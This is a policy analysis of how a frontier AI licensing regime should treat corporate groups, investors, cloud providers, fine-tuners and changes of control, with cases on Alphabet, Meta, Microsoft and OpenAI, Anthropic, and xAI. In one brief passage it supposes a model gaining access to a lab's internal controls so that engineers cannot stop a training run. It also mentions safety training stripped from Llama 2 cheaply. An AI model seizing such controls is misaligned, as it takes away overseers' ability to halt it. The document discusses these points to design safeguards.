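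The regulator should also vet Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. In January 2026, Alphabet had 5,822 million Class A shares with one vote each and 837 million Class B shares with ten votes each, so Class B carries about 59% of the votes. Page and Brin together hold most of the Class B shares. Each holds more than a quarter of them, so both count as controllers under the bank test.

### A separate AI company inside the group

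A regulator could go further and require Alphabet to put its frontier work into one subsidiary, here called LabCo, much as bank regulators require intermediate holding companies and ring-fencing. DeepMind's founders wanted something similar for their own reasons and spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021.

Alphabet would have to move four things:

- Staff. LabCo would have to employ the researchers, engineers and safety teams in both countries. In Britain, employment law would normally carry existing contracts over to LabCo and require Google UK to consult staff first.
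- Weights. LabCo would need to own the models and related patents, and to control every copy.
- Chips. Alphabet's data centers serve Search, YouTube, cloud customers and AI research. Alphabet manages this equipment centrally and charges each business a share of the cost, generally based on usage, headcount or revenue, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. LabCo would have to buy data centers or lease machines under a contract that let it shut them off.
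- Products. All 15 of Alphabet's products with at least half a billion users run on Gemini models. LabCo could keep the weights and answer requests from those products over an internal connection, but engineers at Search would then need LabCo's permission to fine-tune a model.

Separation would give the regulator a license holder with its own accounts and board and few other concerns. Inspectors could see how much LabCo spent on safety without sorting it from Google's other costs. A theft or an unauthorized release would also be easier to trace, because any copy of the weights outside LabCo would be suspicious.

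The drawbacks would be large. Google's engineers would be less able to adapt models quickly to products, and Alphabet might duplicate security teams that now protect all its data centers. Splitting those teams could even leave the weights less secure for a while. LabCo would also depend on Google for most of its income. Google could pay only enough for Gemini to cover LabCo's salaries, which would make LabCo another ResearchCo unless Alphabet had to fund it properly.

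A regulator that ordered separation would also have to check that staff, model weights and machines had moved to LabCo. Otherwise, LabCo could end up as thin a company as DeepMind Technologies.

For now, the gain from separation seems too small to justify the disruption. Google LLC can hold the license and get most of LabCo's benefits through separate budgets, access controls and a named safety executive. But the law should let the regulator order separation later if Google repeatedly fails to produce records or lets product teams overrule safety decisions. That possibility would give Alphabet a reason to make the simpler arrangement work.

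### Staff and companies in two countries

An engineer in London can start a training run on machines in the United States. The American regulator could order Google LLC to stop the run, but its inspectors would have no automatic right to enter the London office. A British regulator could enter the office and question Google UK's employees, but the logs, weights and machines might all be in America. Each regulator could easily assume that the other was in charge, as BCCI's regulators did.

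One of them should lead. That should be the American regulator, because Alphabet and Google LLC are American and the weights probably are too. They could divide the work like this:

| Task | Lead regulator (US) | Local regulator (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Licenses Google LLC and approves Alphabet | Registers Google UK and DeepMind Technologies as part of the licensed group |
| People | Vets executives and controlling shareholders | Vets senior managers in London |
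| Inspection | Examines training systems, weights and group-wide records | Inspects the London offices and checks who has access from there |
| Emergencies | Can stop any run | Can stop any run that London staff work on |
| Penalties | Fines the license holder and its parent | Fines the British companies for breaking local duties |

The emergency powers overlap on purpose so that either regulator could stop a run. Only the lead regulator could let it restart, after hearing the other's reasons. Google LLC would have to accept this rule in its license, since a British order alone might not bind an American company. The regulators should test this rule once a year by having the London office halt a small run in an American data center.

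Britain would need to protect whistleblowers as well as inspect offices. Bot Mutiny reports that some London staff object to the lab's military contracts. Staff who are willing to challenge management may also report safety problems. British law protects workers who take certain concerns to an official body on a government list, so the government should add the AI regulator to that list. Both countries would also have to let their regulators exchange confidential information, ideally within a day of a serious incident.

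The British regulator should be independent of the ministers who buy or promote AI. City AM reported that in December 2025 the government agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind that included a version of Gemini for schools and priority access for British scientists. A minister who wanted the schools project to succeed might be slow to stop the model it uses.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests an industry-funded body under federal oversight, modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. That authority's members are individual brokerage firms, so a body built on the same model would also have to decide which Alphabet company should join. An industry-funded body might hire engineers quickly, but a foreign government could hesitate to give it confidential records, so a federal agency should handle relations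 with Britain.

### Meta: no separate parent

Meta's structure is simpler because its main AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is a unit of Meta Platforms, Inc., which is both the top parent and the main operating company. The licenses for Meta's Llama models name Meta Platforms, Inc. outside Europe and an Irish subsidiary within the EU. Meta Platforms would hold the AI license unless payroll and access records pointed to another company.

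This avoids the problem of a license holder without money, but it leaves no parent company that could promise not to interfere. Meta's advertising executives, who might want to cut a safety test short, would work for the license holder itself. The regulator would have to protect safety decisions inside the company. It could, for instance, require a safety executive who reports to a committee of independent directors, and bar the chief executive from dismissing that person without the committee's consent. The regulator would also have to vet Mark Zuckerberg as a controlling shareholder, since he holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

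A separate AI subsidiary would be more useful at Meta than at Alphabet, because it would create the two levels that an approved-parent agreement needs. It would be about as disruptive as at Alphabet, since Meta builds its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Fines and suspensions when advertising pays the bills

A fine could bankrupt the license holder at Holdco but might be too small to matter at Alphabet. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to the law firm Steptoe. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was $402.84 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*, or about $1 million every 80 seconds. Even the $10 million a day in FRONTIER's July version would be less than 1% of Alphabet's daily revenue.

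A fine based on revenue would work better, but only if the law uses the group's revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum would be about $12 billion for Alphabet as a whole, but about £40 million if the calculation used only DeepMind Technologies' turnover.

Suspending a license to train would also hurt Alphabet less at first than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little besides AI. Advertising brings in nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue. Alphabet reported that in the last quarter of 2025, Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $40.1 billion, while Alphabet-level activities, mainly shared AI research, lost $5.9 billion. A short suspension might even save Alphabet money on computing. A long one would be more serious, because rivals' models could draw users and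 advertisers away from Search.

Suspending permission to use a model would have the opposite problem. Gemini is part of products that billions of people use, so an immediate suspension could disrupt email, maps and search for people who never chose to use a frontier model. A regulator might threaten a suspension but never impose it, and Google would know that.

The license should therefore require Google to keep a backup for each major product, either an older, approved model or a way to run the product without any AI model. The regulator could then suspend a dangerous model while Search and Gmail kept working. Google should have to prove every year that this works by switching a product to its backup for a few hours, starting with a small share of its users.

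## Investors, cloud providers and co-developers

Alphabet runs its own data centers, so licensing Google LLC and binding Alphabet would cover most of the work on Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on other companies. Some of their largest investors also rent computing power to them and sell their models to customers. Two of these investors, Microsoft and Google, train competing models too. A regulator that treated every such partner as part of the developer's group would be supervising much of the technology industry. If it ignored them all, it could order OpenAI to suspend a model while another company kept running a copy.

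### Sorting partners by what they do

Press releases tend to call all of these companies "strategic partners". The regulator should instead ask what each one can do, and set its duties accordingly:

| What the partner does | What it should need |
|---|---|
| Supplies computing power | Limited duties as a supplier |
| Holds shares, with few votes and no special rights | Nothing |
| Influences the developer's decisions | Approval as a controller, if it meets the bank test |
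| Holds a copy of the weights | Limited duties as a supplier, including strict security and obeying stop orders |
| Trains the model further | Its own license, if the changes are large or weaken the safeguards |
| Releases the model under its own name | Its own license to release |

A partner that does several of these things would have to meet the requirements in every matching row. Suppose CloudCo, an outside company, rents machines to ComputeCo and owns 3% of Holdco. It would have only a supplier's duties. If Holdco later gave CloudCo a copy of the weights to run for its own customers, CloudCo would also have to protect them as carefully as ResearchCo does. If CloudCo then released the model as "CloudCo Assistant", with its own rules about what users could ask, it would also need a license for that release. It could reuse ResearchCo's test results for anything it had not changed.

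The row on shares will cover most investors. A pension fund with 2% of Holdco can't stop a training run or copy the weights, and the regulator would learn nothing about the model by vetting the fund's managers.

### What Microsoft has in OpenAI

Microsoft does most of the things listed in the table. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that Microsoft's stake was 32.5% before OpenAI's more recent funding rounds. New share issues reduced the stake to roughly 27% at the recapitalization and to about 25% by June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report for the year ending that month. Microsoft has committed $13.0 billion to OpenAI and paid $11.9 billion of it.

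Microsoft also recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI that year, about twice what it had paid into the company since 2019. The figure includes OpenAI's cloud bills and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

The two companies last changed their contract in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced these terms:

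- Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI's products come out first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI can also sell all of its products through other clouds.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

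An earlier change, in October 2025, committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. More importantly for licensing, the October agreement separated Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research from its rights to models, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules*, an article from the German technology news site heise. The research category left out weights, model architectures and the code for running and fine-tuning models. The special limits on research therefore don't appear to restrict Microsoft's access to the weights or to the code it would need to modify them.

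Microsoft now also develops its own models. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes MAI-1-preview as the first foundation model it had trained entirely in-house. By June 2026, Microsoft had in-house frontier models and was contractually free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026).

### Britain's finding of influence without control

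Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, spent more than a year deciding whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. British merger law has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, the next is de facto control, which means deciding that policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. If an investor moves up a level, that can count as a merger, even if it doesn't buy the whole company. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence but had not moved up to de facto control, so there was no merger to review.

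Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, sets out the CMA's reasons for finding a high degree of influence. All of them have since changed to some extent:

| Source of influence the CMA identified | Later terms |
|---|---|
| A multibillion-dollar investment and informal access to OpenAI's governance | A stake of about 25%, and no power to appoint directors |
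| Exclusive supply of computing power | OpenAI's primary cloud, but with no right of first refusal |
| An exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property | A non-exclusive license through 2032 |

The CMA gave particular weight to signs that OpenAI was becoming less dependent. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, including Thrive Capital, and obtained a credit line from banks. It had also renegotiated its computing contract so that it could build data centers with SoftBank, Oracle and others through the Stargate project.

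On these facts, Microsoft probably has less influence now than in March 2025. Vaithyanathan is more skeptical, arguing that OpenAI's dependence has changed form but not ended. She also argues that such arrangements keep escaping merger law because its test is whether a single deal transfers control. By her count, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI labs and large technology companies since late 2023, and found nearly all of them outside merger law. The $250 billion commitment supports her view, since the right to use other clouds is worth less to a company that has already committed so much to one.

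A licensing law should pay more attention to the finding that Microsoft has material influence over OpenAI than to the absence of de facto control. Microsoft can affect safety at OpenAI without deciding OpenAI's policy. For instance, it could offer scarce machines only for a certain month, which would give OpenAI a reason to begin a training run before its safeguards were ready.

Vaithyanathan concedes that a broader test would also cover a lot of ordinary investment. That is a serious drawback in merger law, where a review can delay or block a deal. In a licensing system, approval as a controller would mostly involve disclosure, background checks and a few promises, so including an investor unnecessarily would do much less damage.

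### The bank test on the same facts

The bank test counts an investor as a controller if it has 25% of any class of voting shares. Microsoft has about 25% of OpenAI, but that figure is for all of OpenAI's equity on an "as-converted basis", which counts convertible securities as if they were already ordinary shares. The regulator has to find out which shares carry voting rights before it can apply the test.

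Microsoft has none of the Class N stock, which the Foundation uses to appoint the directors, but the ordinary shares seem to carry a vote on removing them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on OpenAI's corporate filings, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

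The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General leaves unclear whether Class B stock carries a vote on directors. It gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint directors, but it also requires the Foundation's approval before OpenAI Group issues stock that votes in director elections, except when it issues Class B stock for an acquisition. That exception would seem unnecessary if Class B stock had no such vote. A regulator would have to read the charter to settle this.

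The Federal Reserve generally treats shares as voting shares if they let the holder choose directors or vote on important company policies. A right to remove directors is probably close enough, though Microsoft's lawyers could argue otherwise. The possible results are:

| Do the ordinary shares count as voting shares? | Microsoft's share of them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% or more | Microsoft is a controller |
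| Yes | Just under 25% | The Fed presumes control because of the two companies' dealings |
| No | About 25% | No presumption from its shareholding, but the Fed could still find a controlling influence |

The difference between the first two rows is smaller than it looks, because just below 25%, dealings worth 2% of OpenAI's yearly revenue or expenses are enough for a presumption of control. Microsoft's $24.1 billion would be below that threshold only if OpenAI's yearly revenue and expenses each exceeded $1.2 trillion. In the third row, the Fed would presume control only if Microsoft had at least a third of OpenAI's total equity, slightly more than its earlier 32.5%.

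Microsoft could try to rebut a presumption by noting that it appoints nobody to the board and can't remove anyone alone, but its votes may decide whether other shareholders can. If each share has one vote and the Foundation's stake has shrunk as fast as Microsoft's, the Foundation has about 24% and the remaining shareholders about 51%. Those shareholders would need Microsoft's votes to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. Even then, the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

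On balance, Microsoft looks like a controller under the bank test. This doesn't contradict the CMA, because Congress designed the bank test to cover investors who might influence a bank, including some who don't run it. Under accounting rules, however, Microsoft leaves OpenAI out of the consolidated accounts in its annual report, because it has determined that it isn't the "primary beneficiary" of any investment of this kind. A primary beneficiary would need both the power to direct the activities that matter most to OpenAI's finances and a significant share of the gains or losses. A licensing law that identified controllers from consolidated accounts would therefore miss Microsoft.

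### What Microsoft would need

Microsoft would need its own license to train any model above the legal threshold, whatever its relationship with OpenAI. It would also need approval as one of OpenAI's controllers, but with narrower conditions than Holdco's. It would promise to report any new rights it acquires over OpenAI, and not to use its votes, prices or supply of machines to push OpenAI into skipping a test. It should not have to guarantee OpenAI's fines, because it can't choose OpenAI's managers or take money out of the company at will.

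Approval should not give Microsoft more access to OpenAI's safety records either. Holdco needs to know how ResearchCo's tests are going, but Microsoft is a competitor that could learn from OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI should send those records straight to the regulator.

Microsoft's copies of the models are a more urgent problem. Suppose the regulator finds a dangerous flaw in a model and orders OpenAI to suspend it. OpenAI turns it off in ChatGPT and for its own business customers. But Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for Azure's customers and in its Copilot assistant, and its license to use them lasts through 2032. An order that binds only OpenAI would leave Microsoft's copies running.

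The FRONTIER Act's July text might not fix this. Like ServeCo, Microsoft could argue that a suspension order doesn't cover it, because another company trained the model. OpenAI couldn't solve the problem with a promise to the regulator, because it can't change its contract with Microsoft on its own.

The law should therefore attach a suspension order to the model, so that the order binds everyone who runs a copy. The regulator would need a register of the companies running copies, and the developer could supply most of it from its contracts. Microsoft should also hold a license to release the models it offers under its own name. It applies its own content filters and abuse monitoring in Azure, so OpenAI can't vouch for how those safeguards work.

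### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic has spread its dependence more widely. It made Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner but also uses Google and Nvidia chips. BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two partnerships, notes that Anthropic has not given Amazon rights to its intellectual property comparable to Microsoft's at OpenAI. BCLP regards Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, mainly as a distributor.

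A distributor can still hold the weights. Amazon's documentation has described Bedrock as running copies of outside developers' models in accounts that Amazon staff operate and the developers can't enter. Amazon may have no right to build a new product from Claude's weights, but a thief who broke into those accounts could still steal them. Amazon should have the same duties as Microsoft to secure any copies it runs and to turn them off.

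The bank test would probably not make Amazon or Google a controller of Anthropic, because their Class N stock has almost no votes. Court filings made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of the company, well below a third of the equity, and had no votes or board seat. The test would treat the two companies as controllers only if they held enough voting shares or if their contracts gave them a controlling influence.

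In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the US competition authorities, published a report on what such contracts contain. The FTC had used its legal powers to collect documents about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It found rights of several kinds:

- Board and decision rights. The cloud companies had gained rights to be consulted and some rights of control or exclusivity, which varied from deal to deal. Microsoft had also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up that seat in July 2024.
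- Information rights. The investors could get sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not.
- Spending rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services.

The staff were worried about competition, including the difficulty of switching to another cloud, but did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law. A licensing regulator could use the same evidence. Technical details about an unreleased model could leak from any company that receives them, and a commitment to spend money on one cloud makes it harder to leave a provider whose security is poor.

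BCLP adds that the dependence may be technical as well as contractual. Engineers tune a family of models to one type of chip, and moving the models to another type takes a lot of work. Amazon could therefore have considerable influence over Anthropic without any votes. The same gap in the bank test appeared when Holdco kept only 4% of ComputeCo. Here the regulator can fill much of the gap by giving Amazon duties as a supplier, without deciding whether Amazon controls Anthropic.

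OpenAI and Anthropic also share large investors. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on an investment in Anthropic for the quarter to June. Amazon has pledged up to $50 billion to OpenAI and another $25 billion to Anthropic, according to heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. As with the fund that owned part of Holdco and a rival lab, the law should not count OpenAI and Anthropic together just because they share investors. The regulator should vet any investor in both labs and check that it doesn't pass one lab's secrets to the other.

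### When changing a model makes a firm its developer

Many firms take a finished model and train it further. Requiring each of them to get a frontier license would be excessive, but some changes are large enough to create effectively a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the original training compute becomes the provider of the modified version.

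Suppose ResearchCo trained a model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and an outside firm, MedCo, adapts it for hospitals. A third of the original total is 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

| What MedCo knows | Operations MedCo uses | Line it must stay under | Is MedCo a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original total | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The original total | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Nothing, and it can't estimate the total | 3 × 10²⁵ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

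The last row applies the Commission's rule for cases where the firm can't find out how much computing power went into a model with systemic risk. The Commission replaces the unknown figure with 10²⁵ operations, its threshold for presuming such risk, and takes a third of that. MedCo does the same work in the first and third rows but is a provider only in the third. A licensing law could avoid this difference by requiring developers to tell their customers how much computing power went into the model in total.

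The answer for the first row could be different in California. SB 53 also counts the original training run, so MedCo's total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, above the state's threshold. MedCo could therefore be a frontier developer in California even though it is not a provider in Europe. On a broad reading, a firm that made a much smaller but still material change to the same model could also be a frontier developer.

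The European line is more sensible for most changes, because a firm that adds a small amount of training knows little about how the developer built the model. But computing power is a poor measure of the damage a change can do. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200, far below a third of what Meta spent. A licensing law should therefore have a second trigger for anyone who knowingly weakens a frontier model's safeguards, however little computing power it takes.

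Microsoft would need to watch both triggers. It appears to have the weights and the fine-tuning code, so it could train an OpenAI model extensively and become the developer of the resulting model. OpenAI would remain responsible for the original.

### What SB 1047 asked of cloud operators

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that would have regulated cloud providers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", meaning a set of closely connected machines that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and could be used to train AI. The smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice because real training runs don't reach that speed.

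When a customer used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

- collect the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- check this information again before each further use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses that the customer connected from, with dates and times
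- keep records of what it had done for seven years, and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

Most of these duties resemble the checks a bank makes on new customers. The last goes further, because it would have given an outsider the technical means to stop a run without the developer's cooperation. The bill did not specify when the operator should use that power, such as whether a worrying news report would be reason enough.

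Newsom objected mainly that the bill focused on the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some settings. His veto message did not single out the duties on cloud operators, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, left them out.

### Should cloud providers have duties?

The best reason to give cloud providers duties is that they can find developers who never applied for a license. A company that trains in secret will not file reports, but it still needs thousands of chips, and few companies rent them out on that scale. Cloud records would also help the regulator check what license holders report. Holdco could understate how many operations a run used, and ResearchCo's logs might support the lower figure. CloudCo has different owners, so it would have less reason to falsify its logs.

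A cloud provider can also act when the developer will not, or when the developer's own systems have failed. If a model gained access to ResearchCo's internal controls, the on-call engineers might not be able to rely on their usual way of stopping a run, but CloudCo could still cut off the machines from outside.

Providers would object that they often can't tell what their customers are doing. A cloud company sees how many chips a customer uses and how much data moves between them, but it may have promised not to look at the data, and the customer may encrypt it. Training a large model and running one for millions of users can both use thousands of chips, so the number of chips may not show which one a customer is doing. This is a good reason not to make providers judge whether a model is safe, but a weaker reason not to make them count chips, which they already do for billing.

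A customer could also divide its work among providers, much as Holdco could divide it between ResearchCo and TuneCo. Moving a run from one cloud to another partway through is difficult, but a developer could do the first stage of training with one provider and reinforcement learning with another, so that neither handled a run above 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could require providers to report any customer that passes a lower threshold, such as 4 × 10²⁵, and add up the reports itself.

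Developers that own their data centers would escape duties that apply only to companies renting out machines. SB 1047 avoided some of this by covering anyone who operated a cluster, but requiring a developer to check its own identity and intentions is a weak safeguard. For companies such as Google and Meta, the regulator would have to inspect the data centers directly.

Developers also object that the largest cloud companies are their competitors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could use reports about a customer's training runs to guess when it will release its next model. Vaithyanathan points out that a supplier can already learn much of this through ordinary billing. New reporting duties would therefore add less risk than developers fear, if the law barred providers from using the reports for anything other than meeting those duties.

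The riskiest duty is to keep the power to shut down a customer. A mistaken shutdown could cut off a hospital or bank that relies on the model, and SB 1047's version covered everything the customer was training or running. A provider may also be slow to act against its own interests. Microsoft receives $10 billion a quarter from OpenAI, or about $109 million a day, so it would lose a lot of money by closing OpenAI's account on its own initiative.

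These objections support narrow duties for cloud providers, without a full license. Smith's staged system would give Microsoft a license for its data centers, which makes sense for security at sites that store frontier weights. But a regulator could set security standards for those sites without vetting a cloud company's whole board. A provider's other duties would be:

1. Check that a customer has a license before renting it enough machines for a frontier run.
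2. Report large users of computing power to the regulator, and keep the usage logs.
3. Stop a particular run or model when the regulator orders it, within a time the license sets, and practice doing so every year.

The regulator would decide when to stop a run, so CloudCo would not have to decide for itself whether to cut off a customer. The law should also protect CloudCo from claims for breach of contract when it follows the regulator's order. Without that protection, CloudCo might delay in an emergency while its lawyers check the contract.

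## Keeping the license in the right place when the group changes

Even after a regulator licenses the right company and binds its parent, the group can reorganize over a weekend. On Saturday, January 31, 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, signed an agreement to acquire xAI, his AI company, which develops the Grok models. The merger took effect on Monday. If xAI had held a license, its regulator would have had no working days between the signing and the merger to examine the new parent.

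### Five changes that can misplace a license

Suppose ResearchCo holds the license and Holdco is its approved parent. Any of these changes could leave the license with the wrong company:

| Change | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | A fund buys 30% of Holdco | An investor the regulator has never vetted gains influence over safety |
| Merger | ResearchCo merges into another company and ceases to exist | The license has no holder, or passes to a company nobody has checked |
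| Internal reorganization | Holdco moves the researchers to a new subsidiary | ResearchCo keeps the license but no longer does the work |
| Transfer of weights | ModelCo sends a full copy to a buyer | The buyer can run the model without meeting the license's conditions |
| Hiring of a team | A rival hires most of ResearchCo's researchers and pays to use its technology | ResearchCo keeps the license and the weights, but may have nobody left who can protect them |

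Regulators in other industries have long had rules for share sales and mergers. Copying weights or hiring away a team is harder to cover, because it can happen without any change in who owns the companies involved.

### Consent for nuclear plants and radio stations

The nuclear rule is the strictest. Under *Transfer of licenses*, in the federal regulations (eCFR), nobody may transfer a reactor license "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control" unless the NRC consents in writing. A direct transfer changes the license holder, as when a utility sells its plant, while an indirect transfer changes a company above the holder. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers*, direct transfers are less common, and most indirect ones result from mergers higher up in the group.

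The NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers* explains that merely placing a new holding company over a license holder counts as an indirect transfer. Holdco would therefore need consent to put MidCo between itself and ResearchCo, even though Holdco would still own everything.

An applicant for a direct transfer has to prove the new holder's technical and financial qualifications in as much detail as a new license would require. It must also explain the deal and its purpose. The NRC publishes a notice of each application, and outsiders can ask for a hearing. The rule sets no deadline for the NRC's decision.

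The FCC must find that the transfer of a radio license serves the public interest before consenting to it. It can take enforcement action against companies that close a deal without asking for consent. Broadcasters should apply at least 45 days before the planned date, according to FindLaw. They can use a shorter form for some transfers, generally those that leave the same people in control.

The FCC aims to decide difficult cases within 180 days. Objections are usually due by day 30, and the FCC tries to send its first questions to the companies by day 90. It can pause the 180-day count if a company doesn't answer or if national security agencies are still reviewing the deal. These are only targets, so if the FCC takes longer than 180 days, the companies still can't close the deal without its approval.

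Some changes of control happen before anyone can ask permission. If a person who controls a station dies or becomes legally incapable, the company must notify the FCC promptly and apply within 30 days for approval of a successor, according to CustomsMobile's *Application for involuntary assignment of license or transfer of control*. An AI law would need a similar rule in case Holdco's controlling founder died during a training run.

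### Notice before buying into a bank

Bank regulators require advance notice of many share purchases. Under eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, a buyer must give the Federal Reserve 60 days' written notice before acquiring control of a bank holding company. The bank test's 25% line applies here too. The Fed also presumes control at 10% or more of a class of voting shares if the company has registered its shares with the SEC, as publicly traded companies do, or if nobody else would hold more of that class.

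The Fed adds together the stakes of people who act in concert, and it presumes that close relatives do. If a founder's brother bought 6% of a publicly traded holding company and the founder's sister bought 5%, they might have to notify the Fed together, though they could try to persuade it that they would not have control.

An investor can also buy a right to acquire shares later. The FDIC (2024) presumes that buying options, warrants or convertible securities is the same as buying the underlying voting shares. An AI law should do the same, because investors in AI labs often hold convertible securities. The regulator could then vet an investor when it buys the right, rather than years later when it acquires the shares.

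If a bank regulator doesn't object in time, the buyer can normally go ahead. This protects buyers from open-ended reviews, but an understaffed agency could let a bad owner through just by falling behind.

None of these systems was built for a business like an AI company, which could keep its name but lose nearly all its staff, and most of its value with them. The NRC notes that license transfers generally don't involve significant changes in personnel. That makes sense for a reactor, which stays where it is and needs trained operators on site. An old NRC staff position on licenses for source material (uranium and thorium) didn't even require approval for a sale of the license holder's parent, as long as the license holder kept its name and substantially the same people did the daily work.

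### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI's changes of ownership are a good test of these rules, because Musk controlled the companies on both sides each time.

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2025 | xAI acquires X, formerly Twitter, in exchange for shares | X.AI Holdings Corp. owns both businesses |
| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | X.AI Holdings Corp. ceases to exist, and X.AI Holdings LLC replaces it under SpaceX |
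| May 6, 2026 | Musk announces that xAI will stop being a separate company | Its AI products take the name SpaceXAI |
| June 15, 2026 | SpaceX completes its first sale of shares to the public | Musk still controls SpaceX |

A licensing law that required approval only for a new ultimate owner would not have covered either merger, since SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as transactions "between entities under common control". The nuclear rule would have covered the SpaceX merger because that merger put a new parent over xAI. A bank rule would have covered it too, because SpaceX acquired all of xAI's shares. The FCC would have required an application, though perhaps only the short form.

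Musk stayed in charge through both mergers, but they were still worth reviewing because the companies under him changed a good deal. X brought $12 billion of debt into the group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025). Maginative's *Musk Combines xAI and X in Mega Merger Valued Over $110 Billion* notes that the same bank and law firm advised both sides of that deal, so neither company had its own advisers looking for problems. SpaceX then brought its own board, lenders and rocket business.

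The SpaceX merger also eliminated a company that might have made promises to a regulator. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), a SpaceX subsidiary merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which then merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary that took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The survivor of a merger normally takes on the other company's obligations, so if X.AI Holdings Corp. had been an approved parent, the LLC would probably have inherited its duties, but SpaceX itself would have made no promises to the regulator.

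Under the agreement, the merger could close only if both companies' stockholders approved it and no law or court order forbade it. If a licensing law had required a regulator's prior consent, the second condition would have delayed the closing until the regulator consented. Merger contracts commonly include such a condition, so complying would not require a new kind of deal.

xAI's staff changed as well. Several leading employees left soon after the merger, including a co-founder, and Musk said the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). A regulator that had approved xAI because of its safety team would have needed to know whether that team was still there.

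By May, it was unclear whether xAI would continue to exist as a company. China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) quoted Musk as saying it "will be dissolved as a separate company". In its June 1 filing, SpaceX still defined "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. In July, Social Media Today quoted X's head of product describing SpaceXAI as "a division of SpaceX". None of these statements identifies the legal entity that now trains Grok. A license issued to an xAI company might now have no holder, or be held by a company with no engineers.

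The public share sale involved the most money of these events but changed control the least. SpaceX sold about 639 million shares for $85.7 billion, according to its *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Musk kept the shares that elect most of the board. The dollar value of a share sale is therefore a poor trigger for review.

### Inflection and Groq: the team leaves, the company stays

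In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a startup that had built a chatbot called Pi. They included two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring, but it didn't buy the company. Inflection kept its name, products and intellectual property, and appointed a new chief executive.

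The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still decided that this was a merger. British law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so a merger can occur without the company itself changing hands. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports Microsoft's objection that it had acquired only "bare assets", as any employer does when it hires people. Microsoft also argued that each employee had chosen individually whether to resign, that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and that Inflection remained free to develop its products and license its technology to others.

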